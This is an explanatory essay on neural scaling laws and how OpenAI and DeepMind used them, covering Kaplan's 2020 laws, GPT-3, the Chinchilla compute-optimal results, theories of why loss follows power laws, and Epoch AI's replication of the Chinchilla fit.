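# Neural Scaling Laws and the Strategy of AI Teams Since 2020

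## Scaling laws: terms and early results

Neural scaling laws are measured patterns in how a neural network's errors shrink as the network gets bigger, trains on more data and uses more computation in training. The best-known ones concern language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2020 the organisations that build these models have used scaling laws to decide how large a model to make, how much text to train it on and whether a costlier successor is worth the money. They need such a guide because nobody can tune a very large model by trial and error. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, describes the usual workaround, which is to train a range of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to the model the researchers want.

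### Loss and perplexity

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are word pieces that average four to five characters in English. After "The cat sat on the", a model might give "mat" a probability of 1/4 and spread the rest over "floor", "sofa" and thousands of less likely tokens. The model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. If that token is "mat", the loss is −ln(1/4), or about 1.39 nats. If the model had given "mat" a probability of 1/2, the loss would have been about 0.69 nats, and with a probability of 1 it would have been zero.

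The loss that researchers report, also called cross-entropy, is the average of this number over a large body of text kept out of training. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.39 nats is a perplexity of 4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Before neural language models existed, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next character of a text to estimate how predictable English is. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) points out that language models are now trained to do well at essentially the same guessing game. A lower loss usually goes with better scores on actual tasks (downstream performance), but a given drop in loss, measured in nats, doesn't correspond to a fixed improvement in exam marks or working code.

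### What training costs

Three quantities appear in almost every scaling law. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. D is the number of tokens in the training data. C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). As a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of 6 by counting operations. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running sum, so each token takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which computes how a small change in each parameter would have changed the loss, takes about twice as many operations, because the network must compute these sensitivities for the intermediate values between its layers as well as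 for its parameters. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token. Chinchilla, the model in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, so its training took roughly 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

In this rule, Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embedding tables, which turn tokens into numbers, and the part of the compute that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. That part was small for their 1,024-token passages. Li and colleagues warn that the rule may not hold for models that take in 128,000 tokens or more. It remains the convention for ordinary pretraining, and *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses it.

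### Power laws and the floor beneath them

A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^b. Multiplying x by 10 multiplies y by 10^b, whatever the starting value of x, so the relation is a straight line with slope b on a chart with two logarithmic axes. The exponents for language models are small. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss is roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, a cut of 11%, and another tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰).

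It is hard to judge from the loss alone whether an 11% reduction is a poor return. If the loss starts at 3.0 nats, an 11% reduction lowers it to 2.67, and perplexity falls from about 20 to about 14.5.

A pure power law cannot hold forever because the loss would approach zero, and some text is unpredictable for any reader. For example, a reader who sees "The cat sat on the" cannot be sure whether the next word is "mat" or "sofa". Researchers therefore often add a constant, giving L = E + A·C^−b, where E is the irreducible loss and the second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks with scale. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used this form to forecast GPT-4's loss.

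The constant has little effect over short distances but a large one over long distances. The table compares two invented curves that start from the same loss with the same slope. One is a pure power law with exponent 0.05. The other has a floor of 1.5 nats, and its reducible part falls with exponent 0.10.

| Training compute, relative to the start | Loss, pure power law | Loss, with a floor of 1.5 nats |
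|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 2.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| 10¹² | 0.75 | 1.59 |

A team with measurements over only a tenfold range of compute would have to distinguish a loss of 2.67 nats from one of 2.69 to know which curve it was on. If it chose the wrong curve, its prediction at a million times the compute would be off by 0.38 nats. The survey by Li and colleagues finds no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a fitted law can be extrapolated, and in most of the papers it covers, no model trained had more than a billion parameters.

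Nobody has reliably estimated E, the lowest achievable loss, for language. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted a power law plus a constant to models of images, video and mathematics problems, and interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data, its inherent unpredictability. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, the fit was so good that they judged billion-parameter models nearly perfect. For language, they wrote that even the largest models then available gave no meaningful estimate. One difficulty, shown later by Scheibner and colleagues, is that models keep predicting web text better as they get more preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, while on poetry the improvement seems to level off. A fitted E therefore probably applies to a particular kind of text and length of context, rather than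 to English as a whole.

A loss close to the floor is also weaker evidence than it seems that scaling has stopped helping. Henighan and colleagues took image models whose loss had almost stopped improving with size and trained them further to classify photographs. Classification performance kept improving with model size along a power law. Evidently, reducing the loss by the last fraction of a nat can account for much of what users care about. The floor is a real limit when a task requires more certainty than the data contain. In that case, according to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), no amount of parameters or data is enough, and a firm has to redefine the task.

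### Three places to spend compute

The laws above concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers can also use compute for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Progress in this stage is measured by the share of tasks solved, so a law fitted to pretraining loss does not carry over. Beren (2026) sets the matter aside in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, remarking that reinforcement learning "changes the game yet again".

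Inference, the running of a finished model, is the remaining use of compute. It needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N operations per token, a third of what training takes. A model that processes three times as many tokens for its users as it trained on has therefore used as much compute for inference as for pretraining. More inference compute can also improve answers. The simplest method is to let the model try a problem many times. The online text *Scaling Laws* reports experiments in which the chance of at least one success rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Another method is to let the model reason at length before it answers.

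The three uses compete for the same chips, as they did in 2018, when OpenAI noted that most neural-network computation went to inference.

### What researchers knew before 2020

Power laws in learning predate modern deep learning. Michele Banko and Eric Brill saw something like one in 2001, when they trained programs on larger and larger samples of text to choose between easily confused words. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, made the first broad measurement in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They took subsets of the training data, each twice the size of the last, searched for the best model for each subset, and recorded the error on data outside the training set. They did this for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of processor time.

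Error fell as a power of data size in all four fields, but the exponent differed. For models that predict the next word, the exponent was about −0.066, so halving the loss would take about 36,000 times the data, assuming it didn't reach a floor first. For image classification the exponent was −0.35, so halving the error would take about seven times the data. Earlier theory had mostly predicted −0.5 or −1. Better architectures lowered the whole curve without changing its slope, and two quite different kinds of network had nearly the same exponent for next-word prediction. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and expect the ranking to hold on larger ones, provided the small datasets were large enough for the models to do better than guessing.

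The early results did not explain why the exponents were so small. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers the first explanation that yields numerical predictions for real text. Statistical links between tokens n places apart weaken as n^−β, and in a small dataset sampling noise hides the weak ones. More data lets a model use words further back, but with diminishing returns, because uncertainty about the next token falls only slowly, as n^−γ for a usable context of n tokens. Noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so the data exponent is γ/(2β). Both β and γ can be measured from a text collection, and the prediction matched training runs on a set of children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. Those collections are small, and the theory covers only the case where the amount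 of data limits performance.

The Baidu work did not show how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. The researchers took the amount of data as given and looked for the best model size for it, using as much compute as the search needed. For word-level language models, the best size grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the amount of data. A team with a fixed number of chips has to choose model size and data together, because a larger model uses more compute on each word and so can be trained on less text.

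OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in 2018 and better known as "AI and Compute", estimated the number of operations used to train well-known models. It used the same factor of six for a forward and backward pass, and aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program. It doubled every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years before that. OpenAI expected the growth to continue for a while, since the hardware for the largest runs still cost only single-digit millions of dollars. The estimates showed that developers were willing to pay for more compute, but not how much each further doubling improved performance.

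Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a case for spending on computation in a two-page essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first built human knowledge into their systems. This helped for a time, but those systems then lost to general methods that relied on search or learning and improved with more computation. Sutton argues that because computation keeps getting cheaper, methods that can use more of it win over any period much longer than a research project. The essay is persuasive about which research to drop, but it contains no numbers that would help a reader choose between a larger model and more data. Most of the field also did not accept its argument. In 2020, Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* still called the belief that scale is the main route to intelligence "so unpopular an idea".

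Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues came closest to a budget rule in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019). They varied model size m and data size n together on six image datasets and three text datasets. The core of their formula for the error was the sum a·n^−α + b·m^−β + c, where the first term shrinks as data grows, the second shrinks as the model grows, and c is the floor. When fitted only to models with up to a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, the formula predicted the results of the larger runs with an average error of 4.5% on the ImageNet photographs and 0.5% in a similar test on Wikipedia text.

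Rosenfeld and colleagues also wrote down the condition for using compute efficiently. Training compute is proportional to m × n, so reaching a given error takes the least compute when a 1% increase in data and a 1% increase in model size reduce the error equally. But they never worked this out for an actual budget. Their largest language model had 41 million parameters, their largest text collection had 100 million words, and they used the same training settings at every size. In 2019, nobody had published the values of α, β and b for large models trained on web text, which a team would have needed to apply the condition to a model of many billions of parameters.

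## OpenAI, 2020: the first language-model laws and GPT-3

OpenAI supplied the missing values on 23 January 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues published their measurements of transformers, the type of network behind most language models today. Their smallest model had 768 parameters and their largest had 1.5 billion, excluding the embedding tables. They trained the models on about 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and cut this to as little as 22 million tokens for some experiments.

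"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" examined three situations. In the first, models of every size had ample text and trained until the loss had almost stopped falling, so only their size limited performance. In the second, a fairly large model trained on small subsets of the text. In the third, the researchers fixed the compute and looked for the model size with the lowest loss. In each case, a power law with no floor on the loss fitted the results.

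| What limits the model | Fitted law for the loss | Cut in loss from doubling it | Cut from multiplying it by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute (C), in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 3% | 11% |

A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The data law is the least secure because it covers only two to three orders of magnitude, compared with eight for the compute law and six for the parameter law. Loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text fell almost in parallel with loss on the Reddit pages, which made it less likely that the models were only learning the quirks of one dataset.

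Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of the network hardly mattered when they held the parameter count fixed and varied the number of layers against their width. A model with 6 layers of 4,288 units came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of 1,600 units, the design OpenAI had used for GPT-2 in 2019. A team could therefore stop spending staff time on fine adjustments of depth and width. The type of network did matter, because older recurrent networks matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a model has to use text from much earlier in the passage.

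The first two laws each assume that the other ingredient is unlimited. To cover the cases in between, Kaplan and colleagues combined them:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data, and N_c and D_c are fitted constants. The formula reduces to the parameter law when data is unlimited and to the data law when parameters are unlimited. It implies that a model eight times larger needs only about five times the data to avoid overfitting, meaning learning chance patterns in the training text that don't recur elsewhere. The fit was excellent except on the smallest subset, where one pass through the text took only 40 parameter updates.

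### Why the advice favoured size

The joint formula describes models that train until they stop improving. A team with a fixed amount of compute can do better by stopping earlier, and for that case Kaplan and colleagues fitted the learning curves themselves:

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

S is the number of parameter updates. The first term is the loss the model would eventually reach, and the second is the extra loss from stopping after S updates. Compute is 6 × N × B × S, where B is the batch size, the number of tokens the model processes before each update.

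The budget rule follows from Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition for the best split, applied to model size and updates instead of model size and data. That condition is met when 0.077 times the first term equals 0.76 times the second, so the second term should be about a tenth of the first. The team should therefore stop training when the loss is still about 10% above where it would settle. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that researchers usually kept training until the loss was within about 2% of that level. Stopping earlier reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times larger, about an eighth of the updates and 65% less compute.

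The two terms also shrink at very different rates. A small increase in the number of updates reduces the loss as much as a large increase in model size, so nearly all of any extra compute should go into size. Some should also go into larger batches. Below a certain batch size, which rises as the loss falls, a team can process more tokens per update with little waste and spread the work over more chips. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, the batch as C^0.24 and the number of updates as only C^0.03. Data is batch times updates, so it grows as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a team should train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text, with only about 7% more updates.

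*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict the first two laws, in which loss falls faster with data than with parameters. But those exponents describe models at the end of training, while the budget rule depends on how quickly a model learns during training. DeepMind showed in 2022 that the rule gave far too much weight to model size. The rule itself also allowed considerable leeway, since a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size would need at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

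Kaplan and colleagues recognized that their own laws would eventually conflict. To keep overfitting under control, data should grow as about C^0.54, an exponent twice that of the budget rule. A team that kept following the rule would eventually have too little text for its models to reach the loss that the compute law predicted. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, but warned that these values could be off by a factor of ten either way. The laws had to fail at or before that point, which seemed distant in January 2020. They guessed that the loss there might also reflect the inherent unpredictability of text.

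### GPT-3

Four months later OpenAI announced a model trained with more than a third of that compute. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, and the largest earlier model that used all its parameters for every token, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had 17 billion. Training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter, took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP (3,640 petaflop/s-days).

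Brown and colleagues cite the January laws as the reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". They compare RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 Facebook model with 355 million parameters, with a smaller version of GPT-3 that had 2.7 billion. The GPT-3 version was nearly eight times as large but took about the same compute to train, because RoBERTa-Large had processed many more tokens (2 trillion, counting repeats). OpenAI had plenty of text. Its filtered web crawl alone held 410 billion tokens, and GPT-3 was trained on less than half of them.

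OpenAI did not follow the rule exactly. With the constants in the January paper, the rule gives a model of roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute, depending on the batch size, trained on correspondingly less text. OpenAI used the laws to decide which direction to go in, but something else, perhaps the difficulty of fitting such a large model onto its chips, kept the size down.

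The new models also tested the compute law. OpenAI trained eight of them, from 125 million parameters up to GPT-3, and added six tiny ones to the chart. The power law continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute. Brown and colleagues reported only a "slight (if any) departure", though elsewhere in the paper they allow that the curve may bend a little. Gwern used the curve's formula to estimate GPT-3's loss at about 1.73 nats, and wrote that it had halved GPT-2's loss. That comparison mixes units, because the GPT-2 figure of 3.3 is in bits. In nats it is about 2.3, so the reduction was nearer a quarter. This was still a large gain, and it brought GPT-3 almost to 1.7 nats, around which the January paper had predicted that its scaling laws would break down.

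A lower loss alone would have been a poor result for the money spent on GPT-3, but the model also became more useful. Until then, developers who wanted a language model to translate or answer questions usually had to fine-tune it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples of the task. Brown and colleagues tested whether a large enough model could perform such tasks without fine-tuning. In the few-shot setting, they put a description of the task and typically 10 to 100 worked examples into the model's input, and did not change its parameters.

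On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 86.4% right when given examples, compared with a previous best of 68%. The format of the examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's by 10%, so the ability to learn from examples seems to grow with model size. Across 42 benchmarks, scores with examples rose faster with model size than scores without them. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 71.2%, beating a fine-tuned system that could look up answers in 21 million documents.

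The gains were uneven, and the smooth fall in loss had not shown which tasks would improve. On Natural Questions, which tests finer details from Wikipedia, GPT-3 scored 29.9% against 36.6% for a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters. On a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%. A bug had also left some test material in the training text, so GPT-3 might have memorised some answers. Retraining would have cost too much, so the team rescored the model on questions that had no overlap with its training text. Most scores barely changed, and the researchers flagged or dropped the doubtful ones.

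Few-shot learning appealed to OpenAI commercially because one expensive model could serve many tasks. Brown and colleagues estimated that generating a hundred pages of text took about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents' worth of electricity. A company could spread the cost of training over all the model's customers.

### How far the laws drove the choice

The best evidence is the contributions note at the end of the GPT-3 paper, because it is a first-hand account from the time. It credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the January study, with having "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains", and with using scaling laws to guide decisions about model size and data. It also calls Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, an early advocate of scaling such models, and credits Dario Amodei with designing and leading the research.

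Amodei's belief in scale predated the scaling laws. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), he first saw "very smooth trends" in speech recognition at Baidu, which he joined in 2014. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that in 2017 he had written a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which wasn't specifically about language models. When the venture capital firm a16z asked why he had been confident the scaling results would hold, he named GPT-2, which could pick up a translation task from five examples. Amodei's company now depends on scaling, so he may remember being sure earlier than he was, but his recollections are consistent with one another and with the contributions note.

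As I read the record, the scaling laws turned an existing conviction into a forecast that other people at OpenAI could check, though it would be too strong to call them the origin of GPT-3. The forecast mattered because GPT-3 displaced other research. Big Technology reports that OpenAI gave Amodei 50 to 60% of the company's compute for GPT-3, and puts the project's cost at tens of millions of dollars. Gwern's 2020 estimate was about $5 million for training, which probably covers only the final run. On either figure, a failed run would have prevented most of the work that OpenAI's other researchers could have done with the same chips.

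Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group at OpenAI believed more strongly than most colleagues that models would keep improving with more compute and that scaling alone was not enough. Several members of the group left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic.

### The scaling hypothesis and its critics

Gwern's essay generalized the result into what it calls the strong scaling hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that can grow, they can simply train larger and larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. The essay attributes a weak version to DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. Under the weak version, researchers still have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one at a time, and large amounts of compute help them find each part and then scale it.

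The argument for the strong version is that the last small reductions in loss matter most. A model first learns which letters and words are common, and then which words go together. After that, its remaining errors increasingly involve facts and reasoning. Suppose a story says that Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. A model that understands pronouns will expect "she", but Gwern estimates that this understanding lowers its average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. On this account, a model that could predict text as well as people do would have had to learn whatever people use to predict it.

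Gwern also gave reasons to doubt it. The training signal for reasoning might be so faint that a model would need more text than exists, or the model might keep absorbing surface facts forever. The architecture might stop improving at a mediocre level. Even if a perfect predictor must be intelligent, no feasible amount of training might get close to one. Gwern had expected the curves to start bending by about 100 billion parameters, and changed position when GPT-3 passed that size with little sign of bending. I find this the most persuasive part of the essay because it reports Gwern's own failed prediction.

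Brown and colleagues also quoted critics who had concluded from results on the LAMBADA test that more hardware and data were "not the path forward", because a doubling of model size between two recent systems had gained only 1.5%. GPT-3's score on the same test was evidence against this conclusion. Brown and colleagues largely accepted a second objection, that text alone leaves a model ignorant of the physical world. They noted that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. They wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", and suggested adding images, learning from human judgements and reinforcement learning.

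Gwern reports that many researchers also objected to the cost and thought the field would gain more from work that ordinary laboratories could afford. Gwern is openly scornful of this view and answers that GPT-3 was cheap by the standards of government science. The answer is fair, but it doesn't address who would be able to do the research. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop where one participant compared GPT-3 to a particle accelerator experiment, which needs large teams with many kinds of expertise. Several participants expected the gains to continue in much larger models.

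### The models that followed

Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. That forecast held for about a year. Then Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia built Megatron-Turing NLG, DeepMind built Gopher, and Google built PaLM. The table compares them with GPT-3 and two models from 2019 that learned by filling in missing words. The figures for the first three rows come from Brown and colleagues. Those for the last three come from the developers, except compute, which is calculated as 6ND.

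| Model | Year | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 2019 | 0.355 | 2,000 | 5,600 | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| T5-11B | 2019 | 11 | 1,000 | 91 | 3.3 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2021 | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
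| PaLM | 2022 | 540 | 780 | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Under the 2020 rule, tokens per parameter should fall with training compute C as C^−0.46. Starting from GPT-3, that gives about 1.1 for Megatron-Turing NLG and 0.7 for PaLM. Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on half as much text as the rule implies for its size, and PaLM on twice as much. Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG both stayed close to GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and used the extra compute for more parameters, which looks more like copying GPT-3's recipe than recalculating from the rule. Either way, the mistake in the 2020 advice carried over to some of the most expensive models of the next two years.

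### Why loss might follow a power law

OpenAI bet on the scaling laws without knowing why they held. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theory for any of the laws, which made it hard to tell when to trust them. Several explanations now exist, and they differ in whether anyone could use them to predict an exponent before seeing the loss curve.

One of the oldest explanations of the exponent relates it to the number of dimensions in the data. Suppose the data lie near a surface with d dimensions, and a network with N parameters in effect divides the surface into N patches and fits a flat piece to each. The width of a patch is proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a flat piece grows as the square of the width, and the squared error as the fourth power, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). More dimensions mean a smaller exponent, and Kaplan's 0.076 would correspond to about 53. This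 gives a prediction if someone can measure d independently, but for language, researchers usually estimate d from the internal activity of a network they have already trained.

Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful. If the skill ranked k is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), then a model that has learned the first n skills still incurs loss on all the rarer ones, and the total of that loss shrinks as n^−a. This would explain how a smooth curve can hide abrupt changes, since the model may learn each skill suddenly while its total loss falls steadily. But nobody has a list of the skills in ordinary text with their frequencies, so in practice researchers estimate a from the loss curve it is supposed to explain. Scaling laws may not even require a power law in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues report that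 *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found them in models trained on random walks through networks of points, although the data had no explicit power law.

*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (Liu, 2026) offers a third explanation, based on the model's internal structure. It argues that a language model has to represent many more features than it has units in a layer, so the features overlap and interfere. The resulting error is inversely proportional to the layers' width. The layers mostly reduce error by averaging, which gives a second error term, inversely proportional to depth. The number of parameters, N, grows as depth times the square of width, so if a team increases both in proportion, each term falls as N^(−1/3). This predicted exponent can't be compared directly with Kaplan's 0.076, which assumes no floor on the loss, but it is close to the 0.34 that, as Goldstein notes, DeepMind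 found in 2022 with a formula that included one.

Cagnetta and colleagues' formula for the data exponent, γ/(2β), gives the most specific predictions. For the children's stories, they measured β as 0.88 and γ as 0.325, which gives 0.185. For Wikipedia, the formula gives 0.141, with an uncertainty of 0.025. They got both numbers without fitting the curve of loss against data. But they still had to use a well-trained language model to estimate γ, which is how fast uncertainty falls over long contexts, because counting alone can't measure it. Goldstein objects that such quantities are notoriously hard to estimate accurately. The tests also reached only a few tens of tokens of useful context, whereas large models now train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once.

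## DeepMind, 2022: Chinchilla and more data for smaller models

In March 2022, months after describing Gopher, DeepMind published evidence that the model was about four times too large for the compute used to train it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, examined which combination of parameters (N) and tokens (D) gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute (C). OpenAI had studied the same question in 2020 and concluded that most of any extra compute should go into making the model larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. With 100 times the compute, a team following OpenAI's rule would train a model 29 times larger on 3.5 times as much text, while a team following DeepMind's would increase both tenfold.

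DeepMind based its findings on more than 400 models, which had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, whereas many of the models in OpenAI's 2020 study had fewer than 100 million.

### Three ways to find the best split

All three methods depend on the learning rate, which sets how much a model's parameters change at each update. Developers usually raise it from near zero at the start of training (the warmup) and then lower it gradually until the end. Partway through a long run, the learning rate has not yet come down fully, so the model's loss is higher than it would have been if the developers had planned to stop there.

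The first method used training curves. Hoffmann and colleagues took a range of model sizes up to 10 billion parameters and trained each size four times, with run lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. They lowered the learning rate tenfold over each run. For each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss at that level and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had processed. Straight lines fitted to these points on logarithmic axes gave N ∝ C^0.50 for model size and D ∝ C^0.50 for tokens, where C is compute. Every best point fell in the last 15% of its run, so a team needs to choose the length of a run before starting it.

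For the second method, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Within each budget they trained models of many sizes, and a model twice as large got half as many tokens. Plotting final loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve for each budget, called an IsoFLOP profile. Models on the left had too few parameters, and models on the right were trained on too little text. They fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best size for that budget, and drew a line through the nine lowest points.

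The third method fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Rosenfeld and colleagues had used this form on much smaller models. E is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and by limited data. Once a team knows the five constants, it can calculate the best split between model size and data for any compute budget.

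| Method | N grows as | D grows as | Tokens needed for a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 21 trillion |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 27 trillion |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 94 trillion |

Equal exponents mean the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same at every scale. The training curves gave a ratio of about 20, which became the rule of thumb. Hoffmann and colleagues described the three results as comparable, which is fair for the exponents, but a difference of 0.04 in an exponent becomes a fourfold difference in data at a trillion parameters. The team attributed the fitted formula's lower estimate of N to a slight bend in the data and to the fit treating small runs as outliers. The fitting itself later turned out to be flawed.

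The fixed-budget method gave similar exponents on two other datasets. The exponents for model size and data were both 0.50 on C4, a collection of web text, and were 0.53 and 0.47 respectively on code from GitHub.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods gave an optimal size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. DeepMind trained Chinchilla at the top of that range, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It had the same 80 layers as Gopher but half the width. DeepMind treated the two models' training budgets as equal, although Chinchilla used about 17% more compute by the 6ND rule.

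| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| TriviaQA, with 5 examples | 73.2% | 63.6% |
| Natural Questions, with 64 examples | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | 43.6% | 29.5% |
| LAMBADA, without examples | 77.4% | 74.5% |
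| HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues) | 80.8% | 79.2% |

Chinchilla's MMLU score was above the 63.4% that a group of 73 forecasters had expected the best model to reach in June 2023, 15 months later. It did worse than Gopher on only four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also takes much less computation to run. At two operations per parameter, it needs about 140 billion operations per token, compared with 560 billion for Gopher.

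This was a strong test of the prediction that a smaller model would perform better, because DeepMind made the prediction first and the largest budget in its fixed-budget experiments was about 200 times smaller than Chinchilla's. It is weaker evidence for how much of the gain came from the new split between model size and data, because DeepMind also switched to a better optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter updates), kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training and altered the tokenizer slightly. In a trial on a model with 680 million parameters, the new optimizer and the extra precision clearly lowered the loss on their own. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test passages, so they put more weight on tests such as MMLU than on raw loss. They had only two large runs to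 compare and none at intermediate scales.

### The replication

Two years later, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tried to reproduce the fitted formula. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered it from a chart in the Chinchilla paper's PDF. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its point, and its loss from the point's colour, to within about 0.01 nats. This gave them 240 usable runs, after they excluded five that had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and oddly high losses.

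The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's other two methods implied about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The published 80% interval for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably used fewer than 500.

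One of the lead authors at DeepMind confirmed that the main cause was the fitting program, which had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped early, as if it had already found the best constants. DeepMind had estimated its uncertainty by refitting the formula to random samples of the runs. Those fits stopped early too, barely moving from their starting values, so they agreed almost perfectly. Rounding made the printed formula even less accurate. The paper gives the data exponent as 0.28, but a comment in its source files gives 0.2849. With 100 billion tokens, this difference alone inflates the data term by 13%.

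The corrected fit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

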